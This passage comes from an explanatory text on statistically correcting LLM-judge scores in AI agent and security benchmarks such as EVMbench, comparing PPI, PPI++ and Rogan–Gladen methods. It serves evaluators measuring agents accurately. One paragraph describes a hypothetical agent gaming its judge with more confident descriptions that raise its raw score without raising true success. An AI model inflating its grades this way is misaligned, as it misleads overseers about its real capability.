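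Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on human votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Each set had 41 to 49 labelled votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. The judges, which were poor (J between 0.14 and 0.46), therefore seem to have added little or nothing, even with PPI++.

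PPI requires the labelled runs to be chosen at random. In the first worked example, the evaluator deliberately collected 100 successes and 100 failures. The judge would accept 90 of the successes and 30 of the failures, which is 20 more passes than there are true successes among the 200 runs, so PPI would give 0.40 instead of the correct 0.33. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.33 because it estimates the judge's error rates separately for successes and failures. If the evaluator knows how likely each run was to be labelled, weighting the labels accordingly corrects the PPI estimate.

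### How many expert labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much any method of this kind can gain from a judge. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even if the judge scores an unlimited number of runs, each expert label can do the work of at most this many:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

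The limit depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the judge:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True success rate | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 33% | 1.5 labels |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 2.8 labels |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 5% | 1.3 labels |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 42% | 4.8 labels |
| 1.00 | 0.975 | 46% | 19 labels |

The last row uses the error rates from the test of EVMbench's judge. If those rates hold for real reports, a judge can save almost all of the expert work of matching findings to known vulnerabilities. The row above it shows how much the saving shrinks if over-credit is really 10%. On hard exercises, where agents rarely succeed, even a judge that is right 90% of the time saves less than a quarter of the labels.

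Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit is a problem for testing the newest agents, which may be better than any available judge. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, reductions of more than half were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

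The result may be less restrictive for some security evaluations. EVMbench's judge doesn't have to find a vulnerability, because it is given the human auditors' description, and comparing two descriptions is much easier than auditing a contract. A judge that grades penetration tests without a reference solution doesn't have this advantage. Even a judge that is more accurate than the agent may not greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The judge in the first row is right on 77% of runs and the agent succeeds on 33%, but each label used with the judge is still worth only 1.5 labels used without it.

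Lee and colleagues examined when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than a direct estimate using the same number of labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%. At 90%, the correction is more precise only for true success rates between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

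### Does the correction survive a change of agent?

PPI needs labels from the runs it is correcting, which means a lot of labelling when new agents arrive every month. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen avoids the repeated labelling, because it stays unbiased when the labelled runs and the new runs have different success rates. If that were generally true, an evaluator could label one set of runs and use it for every later agent.

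The argument is that, because the same judge grades both sets of runs with the same prompt, it accepts the same share of successes in both sets and the same share of failures, so only the success rate can differ. The correction doesn't use the labelled set's success rate, so a difference in that rate doesn't make the correction wrong.

The mathematics at the end is correct, and an evaluator can mostly keep the judge the same. However, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt can inflate the judge's scores, so replacing the examples may change its error rates. The paper tested only one judge on one model's answers. It recommends balancing the examples and validating the judge on each new kind of material.

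The weak point is the assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same as long as the judge does. If stronger agents produce more near misses, as they may in audit reports, the judge's over-credit rate rises along with the success rate. Its sensitivity can change too. Dorner and colleagues show this with a simple classifier that grades others, which are right wherever it is right and sometimes where it is wrong. The grader marks those additional correct answers as mistakes, so the best classifier gets the lowest score. A security judge that doesn't recognise an unfamiliar exploit would penalise the most inventive agents in the same way.

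Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail if length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two sets. Evidence from jailbreak judges suggests that this is common. The assumption is safest when the same agent produced both sets and the evaluator labelled more successes than a random sample would contain.

Fiedler tested what happens when the assumption fails. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). The estimates of Gemma 3's lead were:

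| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −13 points | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33 points | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 points | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +15 points | +6 to +24 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong estimate much worse, and the interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave an estimate in the right direction but too large. The error was similar with a second judge, so an unrepresentative sample of labelled questions may have been the cause.

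Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and sharing error rates only if the difference in J is close to zero. This check is useful but can miss a serious problem. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the same judge gave two equally vulnerable models success rates of 46% and 60%, yet J was 0.60 for both because the judge's higher sensitivity on one model exactly offset its lower specificity on that model. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's own test on mathematics questions is another reason for caution. The models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points, with an interval from 3 to 16.

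Gaming that works through the judge always breaks the assumption. If the expected raw score rises while the true success rate stays the same, at least one of the two error rates must have changed. In the earlier example, an agent's more confident descriptions raised its raw score from 54% to 60%, although its true rate stayed at 40%. An evaluator who corrected both scores with the original error rates would get 40% and 50%. The false gain would grow from 6 points to 10 because the correction divides it by J.

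There are two remedies, and both require more labels. The evaluator can label a sample from each new agent or, as Lee and colleagues suggest, estimate separate error rates for groups of runs, such as short and long ones, correct each group's score and combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate in a version of this approach. Grouping works only if the evaluator can sort runs without knowing whether they succeeded. A good way to group audit reports would be by whether they name the right function, which the evaluator can check against the functions in the list of known vulnerabilities.

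### Many verdicts from one run

The variance formula assumes that items are independent. Verdicts on the same run usually aren't, because the judge's errors can be correlated and a run that goes badly fails many requirements at once.

Suppose the 1,000 verdicts in the worked example came from 50 runs with 20 requirements each, and the 200 labels came from ten runs, each with ten requirements met and ten not met. If verdicts from the same run have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size formula from the previous section reduces the 1,000 verdicts to about 208 and each group of 100 labels to about 36. The 95% interval widens from 0.22 to 0.45 to roughly 0.12 to 0.54.

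Evaluators rarely know the correlation, but a bootstrap lets them avoid estimating it. A computer draws whole runs at random, with replacement, from the labelled and unlabelled sets separately, until each sample is as large as the set it came from. It then calculates the corrected score and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler recommends resampling whatever unit matches the design of the evaluation, and keeping two agents' results together when both attempted the same tasks. Fiedler's study doesn't cover dependent items, but drawing whole runs is the usual way to extend the method to them. With only ten labelled runs, the interval would still be rough, since one odd run could change it a lot.

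The right unit to draw when estimating uncertainty depends on the claim. To predict how an agent would do on new challenges, the evaluator should draw whole challenges, because repeated runs of one challenge tend to give similar results. EVMbench's 120 vulnerabilities come from 40 projects, and success depends heavily on the project. None of the 26 configurations that Peng and colleagues tested found either of the two vulnerabilities in one project, while the average score was 88% in two others. If the correlation between results within a project were 0.2, the interval for the best agent's score would widen from 37–55% to about 35–57%.

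The branches of a requirement tree may differ in weight and in how accurately the judge scores them. The evaluator can correct each branch with its own error rates and then take the weighted average. For example, suppose two branches with equal weight both have a raw score of 0.60. If sensitivity and specificity are 0.95 and 0.90 for objectives but 0.90 and 0.70 for operational security, the corrected scores are 0.59 and 0.50, and the overall score is 0.54. This method works only when the overall score is an average. If one violation fails the whole run, the evaluator has to label and correct verdicts on whole runs, as Caldwell and colleagues did in *ScopeBench*.

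### Ratings with no yes-or-no truth

Sensitivity and specificity do not apply to the CTF Competency Index, because an adaptability rating of 0.5 is neither a success nor a failure. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to ratings by estimating how often the judge gives each possible rating for each true one. They tested it on 1,000 simulated conference papers, using six possible grades and a judge that avoided the extreme ones. The judge gave a "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced the figure to 265.

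The number of error rates grows quickly with the number of grades. Six grades require 30, and a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 would require 420. An evaluator could merge neighbouring ratings, but would lose the detail the scale was meant to provide.

PPI is a much better fit because it needs only the average difference between the judge's ratings and the experts'. Suppose the judge gives 500 runs an average index of 0.66. Experts rate 50 other runs, chosen at random from the same evaluation, and their average is 0.58, while the judge's average for those 50 is 0.65. The judge's ratings are 0.07 too high on average, so the corrected index is 0.59. If the standard deviation is 0.15 for the differences and 0.2 for the judge's ratings, the 95% interval is 0.54 to 0.64.

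Chen and colleagues show that the interval can be shorter if the evaluator first estimates which expert score each of the judge's ratings corresponds to. In their simulation, a judge graded items 1, 2 or 3, but the true average for grade 3 was as high as 9. Estimating a separate value for each grade gave the most precise results, though the simpler methods were also unbiased.

The experts have to rate the full record of the run, because if they rated the summary that CTFJudge's judge reads, the correction would miss any mistake in the summary. Their ratings are also a matter of convention. If one expert rates a typical run 0.5 and another rates it 0.7, the corrected index depends on whose ratings the evaluator uses. The evaluator can have several experts rate the same runs and report how far apart their averages are, but cannot calculate which scale is right.

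### What correction cannot repair

A corrected score describes a set of runs as a whole and doesn't identify the judge's mistakes. In the first example, the judge accepted 500 runs and only about 300 of them had succeeded, but the evaluator doesn't know which ones. The corrected rate therefore doesn't help someone who wants to fix the vulnerabilities in a list of accepted findings or study the successful attacks.

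The correction also leaves errors in the expert labels in place. If the experts accept flags that agents found by accident, it will move the judge's score towards the share of runs that ended with a flag, regardless of how the agents got it.

Correction also makes lucky results more likely to mislead. In the worked example, it raised the standard error from 1.6 points to 6. If an evaluator compared 26 equally good agents and published the best score, luck would inflate that score by an average of about 3 points if the scores were raw, and about 12 if they were corrected using a separate calibration set for each agent.

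Collecting more verdicts from the judge can't replace expert labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers judges that compare pairs of outputs and prefer some styles of presentation. If the better outputs also tend to have the preferred style, the judge's choices alone can't separate the effect of quality from that of style, and any method of removing the bias without further information relies on an assumption about its size. The paper proposes testing that assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task. An evaluator with no labels can still calculate the corrected score for a range of plausible error rates and publish the full range of results, which for EVMbench is 41.7% to 51.4%.
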